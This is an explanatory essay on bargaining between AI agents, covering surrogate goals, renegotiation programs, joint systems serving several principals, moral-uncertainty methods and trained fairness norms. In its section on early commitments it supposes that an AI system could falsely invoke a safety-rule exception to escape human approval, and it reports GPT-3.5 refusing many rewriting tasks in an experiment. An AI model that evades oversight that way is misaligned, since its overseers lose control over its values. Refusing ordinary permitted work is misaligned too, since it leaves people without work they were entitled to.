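*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent the goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and weight it equally with preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work as the original, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is not damaged.

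Alice has no reason to object to a surrogate goal, because she keeps her bargaining power, which a commitment never to give in to threats would take away. Bob also doesn't need to work out how likely Alice is to make a threat or what payment would satisfy her.

If Bob's agent gives both goals equal weight, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to buying advertisements. Bob can give her one by making the surrogate threat, burning money, slightly more effective. For example, a threat to burn $100 might influence the agent as much as a threat to spend $110 on advertisements. Alice then prefers the surrogate threat because it costs her less to carry out. The saving also compensates her for the risk that the agent doesn't really have the surrogate goal.

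The goal has to be credible, because she will still threaten the advertisements if she thinks the agent is only pretending to have it. Bob has a reason to pretend, since he loses nothing when she burns her money.

### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could get language models to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model was supposed to ignore.

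The team compared four methods:

- *Simple prompting* explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- *Three-step prompting* used separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The model that made the decision never saw the surrogate threat.
- *Three-step prompting with a trained translator* added further training for the rewriting step.
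- *Fine-tuning* trained a model on examples of the desired responses.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, three-step prompting came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. The team also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, since an agent that wasted resources protecting strangers' money would be a poor representative. Three-step prompting changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when it didn't.

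These results come from models that have since been replaced, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results covered just 55 scenarios. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the team had to adjust the instructions to get baseline behavior worth preserving.

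The experiment tested only the target of the threat, not whether a threatening agent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money. The models could also only give in or refuse. If Bob could respond to hostile advertisements by running his own, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money should be.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Surrogate goals change what an agent tries to prevent, whereas a *renegotiation program* keeps the agent's goals the same and adds a second stage to the bargaining. The program first makes its usual demands. If they lead to conflict and the other side also has a renegotiation program, each program proposes outcomes that would be better for both sides than the conflict, and they adopt one that both have proposed.

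DiGiovanni illustrates this with two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both accept a struggle for control in which the device isn't used. The system that demanded an equal share might still lose everything.

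The two sides could disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would give them a second bargaining problem. In the example with the resource worth 100, one side might propose that a clash leave them with 20 each, and the other that it leave them with 30 and 10.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that, under certain conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation and to be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. The players can secure these payoffs without first agreeing on a particular improvement.

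In the supply contract, the retailer's lowest payoff from an efficient outcome is 2, under the flexible contract, and the manufacturer's is 1, under the volume contract. After a clash, the retailer's agent can offer every outcome that gives the manufacturer no more than 1, and the manufacturer's agent can offer every outcome that gives the retailer no more than 2. The best outcome that both agents can offer gives the retailer 2 and the manufacturer 1, the same as in Armstrong's proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness. With these offers, neither firm gets more from a clash than it would have got by conceding.

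These commitments don't discourage holding out either. An agent that can't do worse by clashing than by conceding has no reason to concede. If both agents always held out, the firms would get 2 and 1, less than the 2.67 and 1.33 they average in the random equilibrium of Zeuthen's procedure. The players in the model choose their programs independently, which ensures participation independence, but a player that expects the other to renegotiate can still pick a more aggressive program from the start.

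The guarantee is also weak in some negotiations. If two sides can divide a resource in any proportion, giving everything to one side is efficient, so each side's lowest efficient payoff is 0. Renegotiation protects them from conflicts that are worse than getting nothing, such as a war that destroys what they already own, but it doesn't guarantee them the 20 in the earlier example. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than the lowest efficient payoff.

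### Promises that can be checked afterwards

Program games assume that the players can read each other's code, but few companies would let a competitor inspect their negotiating agent. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check just by watching what happens.

One kind is *disarmament*, a promise not to take certain actions. Suppose each side in the example normally spends 10 on weapons before the talks, because each is better off arming whatever the other does. If both promise not to arm, each saves 10 whether they settle or clash. Adding the same amount to all of a side's payoffs doesn't change its incentives, so both should make the same demands as before. Anyone who later sees a weapon knows that its owner broke the promise.

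Another kind uses a *token game*, in which the players announce actions without taking them. They commit in advance to what they will do after each combination of announcements. For example, they could commit to the milder clash if both announce a demand of 60. An observer can compare the announcements with what the players do next.

In the 60–40 example, however, this promise would encourage higher demands. A side's incentives stay the same if all its payoffs rise by the same amount or are multiplied by the same positive number. The settlements already divide the full 100, so only the payoffs from a clash can improve for both sides, and improving those alone makes announcing 60 less risky. The principals would still need agents that treat the milder clash as seriously as the original one.

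### Refusing to take part

A side might refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it hopes that the danger of a ruinous clash will make the other side concede. The other side can guard against this by making the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part. The side that refuses then gives up the 20 it would have received in the milder clash and gets no concession in return. An agent can also offer the milder clash only to opponents that don't demand more from agents willing to take part than from those that refuse.

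This defence requires each agent to know how the other would have bargained in different circumstances. If an opponent demands 60, for example, the agent must also know what the opponent would have demanded if the agent had refused to take part. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify if the principal gives it to the agent and then leaves all the bargaining to that agent. Whether this works is an open question.

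Opponents may also rely on cruder information. If agents that accept milder clashes tend to be more accommodating in general, an opponent could demand more from all of them. DiGiovanni acknowledges this objection and reports a flaw in one of the published renegotiation algorithms. The algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed this formally.

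Oesterheld has also questioned the original framework. A principal may agree that the new instructions are better than the default ones but still prefer a third set. For example, it might do better by publicly committing its agent to a demand of 60 before the other side can commit to anything.

### Commitments made too early

AI systems that made hasty commitments could lose the chance to adopt a safe Pareto improvement. With surrogate goals, it may also matter whether the goal is adopted before or after the demands are chosen. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it chooses its demands has something to lose from the threats those demands provoke. A principal that fixes the demands first and adds the goal later knows the threats won't hurt it, so it can demand more, and other parties have less reason to cooperate.

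Safety rules might also stop an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt the goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible, and says it expects this to add little risk. That seems optimistic, because a system could claim that the exception applied in order to escape the rule.

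DiGiovanni thinks highly capable systems would probably discover safe Pareto improvements without help, but is not certain enough to ignore the problem, because a single early mistake could rule the option out. The case for working on it now therefore depends on how likely such mistakes are, which nobody has measured.

### Testing current models

Under the agenda, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk plan to test current models for behaviour that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. They also want to find out when agents would choose to take part in them, and use the answers to persuade AI companies to keep the option open. They are preparing to hand over some of the research to AI systems, although they have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

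The researchers will test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, including when a user asks for one. They will also test whether models overlook a safe Pareto improvement that is clearly advisable, misunderstand an explanation of the concept, or are overconfident about questions that experts dispute. They plan to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to other agents, and then to simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. They will also test whether simply giving a model information about safe Pareto improvements improves its behaviour.

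This work is at an early stage. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the group has posted a brief report on its first tests and is building a benchmark of how well models understand the concept, but it gives no failure rates. The update describes very limited staff capacity as the main obstacle and announces a four-week course in August to train more researchers. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for further tests and roughly defines which answers count as clear failures.

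The group predicts in its agenda that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how much can be learned about future models from current ones. If the tests are uninformative, the group plans to concentrate on the theory and on preparing AI systems to help with it.

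## One system built to serve parties with different values

Two principals could avoid bargaining between their agents by sharing a single system. Torges presents this as one of two options for developers who want to prevent conflict between AI systems. The other is to build separate systems that are compatible. With a joint system, the retailer and the manufacturer would negotiate once, over how much weight it should give each firm, and the system would choose every contract after that.

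### Harsanyi's weighted sum

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests what form such an agreement should take. Suppose each member of a group compares uncertain prospects by their average utility, the group does the same, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For two parties, this is

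w1·U1 + w2·U2

A lottery's value to each member is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The group's score has to average in the same way, and a weighted sum of the members' scores is the only formula that does.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the retailer's weight is w and the manufacturer's is 1 − w, the volume contract scores 4w + (1 − w) and the flexible contract scores 2, so the system chooses the volume contract whenever w is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the contracts tie with each other and with every lottery between them. The Nash rule favours a fair coin toss between the contracts, but no weights make that toss the system's unique choice.

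Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Parties that need a joint system may well disagree about those too.

### Bets between the owners

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two nations or a couple buying a household robot, who want one machine to serve them both but have different beliefs about what it will encounter. Each knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. Critch asks which policies for the machine are Pareto-optimal when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

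The machine can choose between policies at random, so the possible pairs of average utilities form a region with no dents in its edge. For every point on the Pareto frontier, there are weights that make it the best available. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises

w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2]

where E1 and E2 are averages calculated from each party's own beliefs. Once the machine has observed something, o, it has to maximise

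w1·P1(o)·E1[U1 | o] + w2·P2(o)·E2[U2 | o]

where P1(o) and P2(o) are the probabilities that the parties gave to that observation. The machine in effect multiplies each party's weight by how strongly that party expected what happened. If both expected it equally, the weights keep their ratio and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and can split it or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the chances are reversed. Suppose they start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to red, so after rescaling Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores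 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets all of it, whereas Bob would get all of it if the cake looked green.

Beforehand, each thinks they have a 90% chance of getting the whole cake, so each expects 27, which is better than the 20 from splitting it. No machine with fixed weights can give both of them this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the machine splits the cake whatever the colour. With any other weight, it can't give both of them what the bet offers.

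A bet of this kind can also help settle the dispute over the supply contract, because the two agents disagree about demand. The retailer's agent thought the chance of strong demand was 25%, and the manufacturer's thought it was 75%. Suppose the payoffs from the two contracts don't depend on demand, and a joint system with equal starting weights sees the demand before choosing. If demand is strong, the retailer's weight falls to 1/4 and the system chooses the flexible contract. If demand is weak, the retailer's weight rises to 3/4 and the system chooses the volume contract. The retailer expects 3.5 and the manufacturer expects 1.75, so both prefer this to a coin toss, which would give them 3 and 1.5.

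These shifts accumulate, even when each one is small. If Alice gave a second event a 90% chance, Bob gave it 10%, and it happened, her weight would rise to almost 99%. If one party gave each of ten events a 60% chance, the other gave each 50%, and all ten happened, the first party's weight would rise from 50% to 86%.

### Fair beforehand and fair afterwards

If the cake looks red, Bob gets nothing from the robot, even though he owns half of it. He can't claim he was deceived, because he knew Alice's beliefs and accepted the terms, and he would have received the whole cake if it had looked green. Critch adds that parties who reject such shifts forgo gains when they choose the policy.

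But those gains exist only in their forecasts. A whole cake is worth 30 to one person and two halves are worth 40 in total, so the bet lowers the total whatever the colour. If the real chance of red is 50%, each gets 15 on average instead of 20. Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27, so their agreement doesn't show that the bet benefits them both, though unanimous agreement is usually a good sign of that. The bet over the supply contract is easier to defend, because if the real chance of strong demand is 50%, the firms average 3 and 1.5, the same as from the coin toss.

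Bob has some protection if the utilities are accurate. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, splitting it would score 28 even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the robot would split it. Only parties that were willing to gamble end up with extreme results.

This is a reasonable defence of a bet between two informed adults over a cake. It is much weaker if two governments build a system that will influence their countries for decades, because citizens who never accepted the bet would lose influence when their government's forecasts failed, even though their interests would matter just as much as before. A minimum weight for each party would limit this loss, but would also rule out some bets that both governments wanted.

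### Three ways to combine moral views

Critch points out that the same mathematics describes a single agent unsure which of two outlooks is right, each combining a view of how the world works with a view of what to pursue. The weights are then the agent's *credences*, or degrees of belief. Philosophers ask a similar question about how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Their answers can be adapted to an AI system by replacing the person's credences with the shares of people who hold each view.

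- *Maximising expected choiceworthiness* means scoring each option by how strongly each theory supports it, then choosing the option with the highest average score, weighted by credence. This resembles Harsanyi's sum, with theories in place of people. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe adding up utilities as the most commonly accepted way to find a compromise, and contrast it with a contractualist alternative.
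- In a *moral parliament*, imaginary delegates negotiate and vote on behalf of the theories, with seats in proportion to credence. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea and called it a kind of metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed it and recommend *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer a small minority something.
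- A *bargaining-based target* is the agreement that the different views would reach by negotiating. Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, proposes one for AI systems, arguing that parliaments and expected choiceworthiness both fail to select attractive compromises when these are available.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a bargaining method for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has a representative, who receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can trade, and they choose an option by the Nash rule, with gains measured from what would happen if each spent its share alone.

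In one of their cases, Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in two theories. Total utilitarianism implies that adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism implies that bringing people into existence is bad. The theories score her options as follows:

| Use of the money | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility programme | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception programme | −10 | 10 |
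| Half to each programme | 0 | 0 |
| Malaria nets | 3 | 3 |

If the representatives spend their shares separately, one funds a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two cancel out. Malaria nets give each theory a gain of 3. The product of these gains, 9, is the highest of any option, so the bargaining method selects the nets.

A parliament's decision depends on its voting rule. By simple majority, 51 utilitarian delegates out of 100 could fund the fertility programme. Suppose instead that each side has 50 delegates and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Each side's expected value is then 0 if everyone votes for their favourite and 3 if everyone votes for the nets. The two sides should agree on the nets, but the deal has to be binding, because a single utilitarian delegate could raise the utilitarians' expected value by 0.07 by switching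 to the fertility programme. Lloyd's criticism therefore applies better to a parliament that only votes than to one that can make and enforce deals.

Expected choiceworthiness also selects the nets, which average 3 while the two programmes average 0. But this assumes that a score of 10 means the same under both theories. If the anti-natalist scores all counted ten times as much, the contraception programme would average 45 and the nets 16.5, so the method would no longer select the compromise. A factor of 1.9 would be enough to change the result. Bargaining would still select the nets, as Kaczmarek and colleagues show, because the Nash rule is scale-invariant. The delegates would also still make their deal, since each side compares the options on its own scale.

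Newberry and Ord claim that parliaments have a further advantage because they can choose compromises that expected choiceworthiness would reject whatever the credences. For example, two theories might each give 10 to their own favourite option, 0 to the other's favourite and 4 to a compromise. But under proportional chances voting, two equally large groups of delegates would each expect 5 from voting for their favourites, so they would also reject this compromise.

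### What each method gives up

A method that ignores the scale of the scores can't account for a decision that is a matter of life and death under one theory but makes little difference under another. Expected choiceworthiness can account for this, but only if someone can compare the theories' scores, and Newberry and Ord report no widely accepted way to do so. It is also open to *fanaticism*, in which a theory with very little credence dominates because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person.

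A parliament's majority votes can be inconsistent. If three groups of equal size rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can also make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have chosen. The delegates could avoid this by settling all decisions together and trading concessions across them, but Newberry and Ord think such a decision would be too complex to give much practical guidance. This difficulty matters for an AI system that makes thousands of choices.

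Bargaining needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, observe that theories inside one person's head don't literally bargain, so there is no obvious fact about what that outcome would be. They consider several candidates, including doing nothing, letting a randomly chosen theory have its way, and the worst available result for each theory. The choice affects how Jane should divide her money. If her credence in utilitarianism is 60%, measuring gains relative to doing nothing puts all of it into nets, while measuring them relative to separate spending, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do, puts 12% into the fertility programme.

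Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better overall. Their objection is weaker for real parties that share an AI system, because failed talks would have a definite outcome. But real parties, unlike theories, can also make that outcome worse for each other.

### Setting the first weights

Critch acknowledges that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. His theorem reduces the negotiation to a choice of starting weights, but the parties can still disagree about the weights. When the retailer and the manufacturer argue over whether the retailer's weight should exceed 1/3, they are still arguing over which contract to sign.

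Sometimes the exact weights hardly matter. In the cake example, any starting weight for Alice between 18% and 82% leads to the same policy. For a system that serves a whole population, the weights could come from surveys. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023), which combines a moral parliament with ranking-based Borda voting, measures what percentage of each respondent's choices in moral dilemmas clearly fit each ethical theory. Someone would still have to decide whom to survey and which theories to include.

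Equal starting weights can also be unacceptable to one side. Suppose Alice still thinks there is a 90% chance of red, but Bob now thinks it is 70%. If the cake looks green, Bob's weight rises to 0.75 and he gets all of it. If it looks red, his weight falls only to 0.44, and the robot splits the cake. Alice expects 18, less than the 20 she would get if the robot always split the cake. She would be right to demand a higher starting weight or refuse the arrangement.

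### False reports

Bob might claim to believe 70% when he actually agrees with Alice. An honest report would give each half the cake whatever its colour. Lying raises his average from 20 to 21 and lowers Alice's to 18. Critch's model excludes this by assuming that the parties know each other's real beliefs.

Like the utilitarian rule, a weighted sum also rewards parties for inflating their utilities. If the manufacturer triples the utilities it reports, a joint system with equal weights switches from the volume contract to the flexible one. Scaling up reported utilities doesn't help under the Nash rule, but a party can still gain by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal, a problem Critch also raises.

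Even an honest party may struggle to report its values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes "human values" as notoriously imprecise and hard to define for a machine. A system could instead infer them from behaviour, but people who knew this could change their behaviour to influence how much weight the system gives each party's values.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests letting each party share information privately with the system, under rules that give nobody a reason to regret being honest. Some auctions have rules like this for bids. Privacy would stop the manufacturer from using the retailer's limit against it, but both firms would have to trust the system with their secrets.

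### Staying out and leaving

Critch studies joint systems because he thinks parties who can't agree on one will probably build competing systems. Between nations, this could mean an arms race that leaves less time for safety work. An arrangement that is fair in theory has no effect if a necessary party expects to do better alone.

Some people may have good reason to fear joining a shared system. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is a proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* criticises a parliamentary version from the standpoint of Steve, an ordinary person. The system would act on other people's preferences about Steve without giving him any meaningful influence over which ones it adopted. Under proportional chances voting, if one delegate in a hundred wants Steve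 harmed, there is a 1% chance of it happening unless the others trade for that delegate's vote. The post argues that governments negotiating over such a system would probably reject it for this reason.

People affected by a joint system may never get the chance to refuse it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that these people need good reasons to accept the system's morally controversial decisions. They argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles all fail to provide those reasons.

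A party that joins willingly may want to leave once its weight has fallen. After the cake turns out to look red, Bob would gain by switching off the robot if that got him even a small piece. If Alice expects this, she can't count on getting the whole cake when she wins, so the bet is worth less to her from the start. The retailer has less reason to leave after losing its bet on demand, because the flexible contract still gives it 2 and leaving gives it nothing. A joint system is therefore more stable if every party does better by staying than by leaving, both when it signs and after each observation. Meeting that condition may require giving up the largest bets.

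## Training a fairness norm into an agent

Principals who won't share a system can still have fairness built into their separate agents. Each agent would then look for a fair agreement by itself, without an arbiter or any earlier contact with the other side. A developer can put the norm in several places:

- *A term in the reward.* A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. The developer adds a bonus or penalty that depends on how the other parties fare.
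- *A fixed decision rule.* The developer writes a formula for fairness into the program, which applies it to every negotiation.
- *Fine-tuning.* The developer gives a finished language model further training on examples of fair judgments, or rewards it for fair moves in practice games.
- *A written instruction.* The developer describes the norm in the prompt or uses the description in training. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, summarise one such method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of a written "constitution" and then trains on the revisions.

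A developer can read a decision rule and work out which agreement it will produce, but has to infer a trained network's norm from its behaviour because the network contains no such rule. A written instruction is also readable, but it leaves the meaning of "fair" in each case up to the model.

### Envy and guilt as penalties

Much of this work began with reward terms. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a model of human behaviour from economics and applied it to small neural networks. With N players, agent i tries to maximise

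Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where r stands for the players' rewards and the sums run over the other players. The first penalty, with weight α, applies when others have more than the agent and works like envy. The second, with weight β, applies when the agent has more than others and works like guilt. Players earn rewards at different times, so the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

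Groups of five agents played two games, Cleanup and Harvest, and selfish learners did badly in both. In Cleanup, players collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only where players leave other apples nearby unpicked. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem, and two of the five agents regularly cleaned up for the rest. Envy didn't help there, because agents didn't learn to clean from being fined. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. A single envious agent could make the whole group harvest sustainably by fining those who took too much, but the group lost a large share of its gains to the fines.

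When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy and guilt penalties, the benefits disappeared. They conclude that the penalties work as an early warning, arriving immediately when overharvesting would hurt the group only much later. The penalties may therefore do less for a system that can already foresee the consequences of its actions.

Envy can also be harmful. In another test, one agent had twice as many apples as its neighbour, and the neighbour could press a button to destroy them. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

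The same thing can happen in the supply contract, where the payoffs are (4, 1) for the volume contract and (2, 2) for the flexible one. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, the manufacturer's agent scores the volume contract at 1 − 5 × 3 = −14 and prefers no deal. The retailer's agent scores it at 4 − 0.05 × 3 = 3.85 and still prefers it to the flexible contract.

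If the retailer's agent knows this, it has to accept the flexible contract. The manufacturer therefore gains from having an envious agent, whether or not it cares about fairness. If the retailer's agent doesn't know, or holds out anyway, both firms get nothing. Guilt would have to be much stronger to prevent this, because the retailer's agent would prefer the flexible contract only if β exceeded 2/3.

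### A target for the other side's share

Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If an agent earns r and the others earn r̄ on average, the observed angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

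and the agent maximises

U = r − w · |target angle − θ|

where w sets how much the target matters. A selfish agent has a target of 0°, one that wants equal shares has 45°, and a pure altruist has 90°. In the supply contract, the retailer's agent observes an angle of 14° under the volume contract and 45° under the flexible one. With a target of 45°, it prefers the flexible contract if w is above about 0.065 per degree.

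McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Cleanup and a version of Harvest in random groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
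|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All want equal shares (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruists (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Harvest, the agents with a target of equal shares (45°) earned nearly equal amounts, but less than half as much as the altruists. In Cleanup they earned almost nothing. This may be because an agent can meet the target even when everyone is equally poor.

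The altruists earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Each wanted the others to have the reward, but some agent had to take it, and a few specialised in doing so. Two generous agents in the supply contract fail for a similar reason.

The mixed populations avoided this problem. In Harvest, the median agent earned 27.8 across the mixed populations and 15.8 across the uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. These averages cover populations with very different targets, so they don't isolate the effect of variety. McKee and colleagues also chose w by testing populations of altruists, which may have put agents whose target was equal shares at a disadvantage.

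### Rewarding equal averages

Neither of these reward terms guarantees a fair result. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed one that does under certain conditions. Let uᵢ be an agent's average reward so far and ū the average over all agents. The *fair-efficient reward* is

(ū / c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where c is a constant that scales the top of the fraction and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The top grows when the group as a whole does better. The bottom grows when the agent is either above or below the average, so an agent with too much loses as surely as one with too little.

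Jiang and Lu prove that if every agent learns the best policy for this reward, the agents use all the available resources and share them equally. They assume the agents can divide the resources in any proportion over time.

A single learned policy had trouble pursuing efficiency and fairness at once, so each agent instead had a controller that switched between several simpler policies. One policy collects as much reward as possible, and the others hold back in different ways. Agents with below-average reward tended to use the first policy, and agents with above-average reward tended to use the others.

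In one experiment, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time, so an equal share was 25% of the time.

| Agents | Resource in use | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| Envy and guilt (α = 5, β = 0.05) | 72% | 4% | 35% |
| Each maximises the group's average | 84% | 5% | 46% |
| Fair-efficient reward | 90% | 18% | 28% |

Fairness reduced the group's output by about 6% here. In a second experiment, where agents that ate more became bigger and faster, fairness did not reduce output. Ten selfish agents ate 791 items in total, with one eating more than 200 and another only 1. The fair agents ate 830, and each got between 79 and 94.

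These results depend on resources that agents can divide finely. With indivisible contracts, the reward can be higher for a deal that is worse for everyone. Suppose the two firms could choose only between payoffs of (4, 3) and (2, 2). With c = 4 and Jiang and Lu's value of ε = 0.1, the first option scores 3.6 for each agent and the second scores 5, so both agents would turn down the contract that both firms prefer. An envious agent for the manufacturer, with α = 5, would also choose (2, 2), because it scores the better contract at 3 − 5 = −2.

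### Fine-tuning language models

The networks in these experiments learned about fairness only from the reward. A language model has already learned many conflicting ideas of fairness from its training text, so researchers have recently tried to make it follow one of them consistently.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a simple way of doing this with GPT-4o. The researchers chose a utility function, calculated the best decisions under it in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, and fine-tuned the model on those decisions. They built a selfish agent this way and also a moral one, based on an economic model called *homo moralis*. Such an agent cares partly about its own payoff and partly about what it would get if the other player behaved as it does:

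U = (1 − κ) · (own payoff) + κ · (own payoff if both act this way)

where κ, from 0 to 1, is the weight on morality. Take Yudkowsky's payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. When both players move at once, defecting always brings the agent 2 more than cooperating, and universal cooperation brings it 1 more than universal defection. The agent therefore cooperates if κ exceeds 2/3, whatever it expects the other player to do.

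When one player moves first, its choice also depends on how it expects the other to respond. Even a selfish first mover should cooperate if it thinks that 80% of partners will return cooperation and that none will reward defection, because cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 2 for defecting. The researchers had to give their agents fixed beliefs about the other player to calculate the training examples. A model trained this way may learn those beliefs along with the morality, and they may be wrong about the partners it meets later.

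Training on a single game also leaves open whether the model has learned a principle or only the right answers in that game. The researchers therefore tested their agents on other types of game. *MoralReason* (2025), which cites Tennant and colleagues on moral alignment, focuses on this question. It applies reinforcement learning to a model's reasoning to bring the model's decisions closer to a chosen moral framework. It then tests the model on scenarios that were not in the training, using an *alignment score* that measures how strongly the model prefers the actions the framework recommends. During the test, the model's general instruction is only "You are a helpful assistant," because a prompt that mentioned ethics could produce the right answers without any lasting change in the model.

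A model that passes such a test has applied a framework to new dilemmas. Negotiation is harder because the other party can reply and press for more. According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), earlier studies showed that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

### Steering proposals towards the Nash solution

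A developer can also correct an agent's proposals as it produces them, without changing its learned behavior. Singh and colleagues do this with a small diffusion model, the type many image generators use. The model doesn't negotiate in words but outputs a pair of utilities, one for each party. It takes three numbers about each party as input: the utility of having no deal, a budget and a priority weight.

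The model starts with random numbers and refines them in 10 to 15 steps. In the later steps, the program also nudges them towards lower values of a penalty, roughly

−a · Σ log(uᵢ − dᵢ) + b · (shortfall below no deal) + c · (excess over the frontier)

where uᵢ is a party's proposed utility and dᵢ its utility without a deal. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the gains, so the first part pushes the proposal towards the Nash solution. The second part keeps both parties better off than with no deal, and the third keeps the proposal within what is possible.

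Singh and colleagues used one artificial dataset and two collections of human negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and in Deal or No Deal, they divide books, hats and balls. The figures give the product of the parties' gains as a percentage of the best possible product.

| Dataset | Network that imitates past deals | Diffusion without guidance | Diffusion with guidance |
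|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 40.1% | 24.3% | 99.45% |
| CaSiNo | 0.03% | 5.6% | 54.2% |
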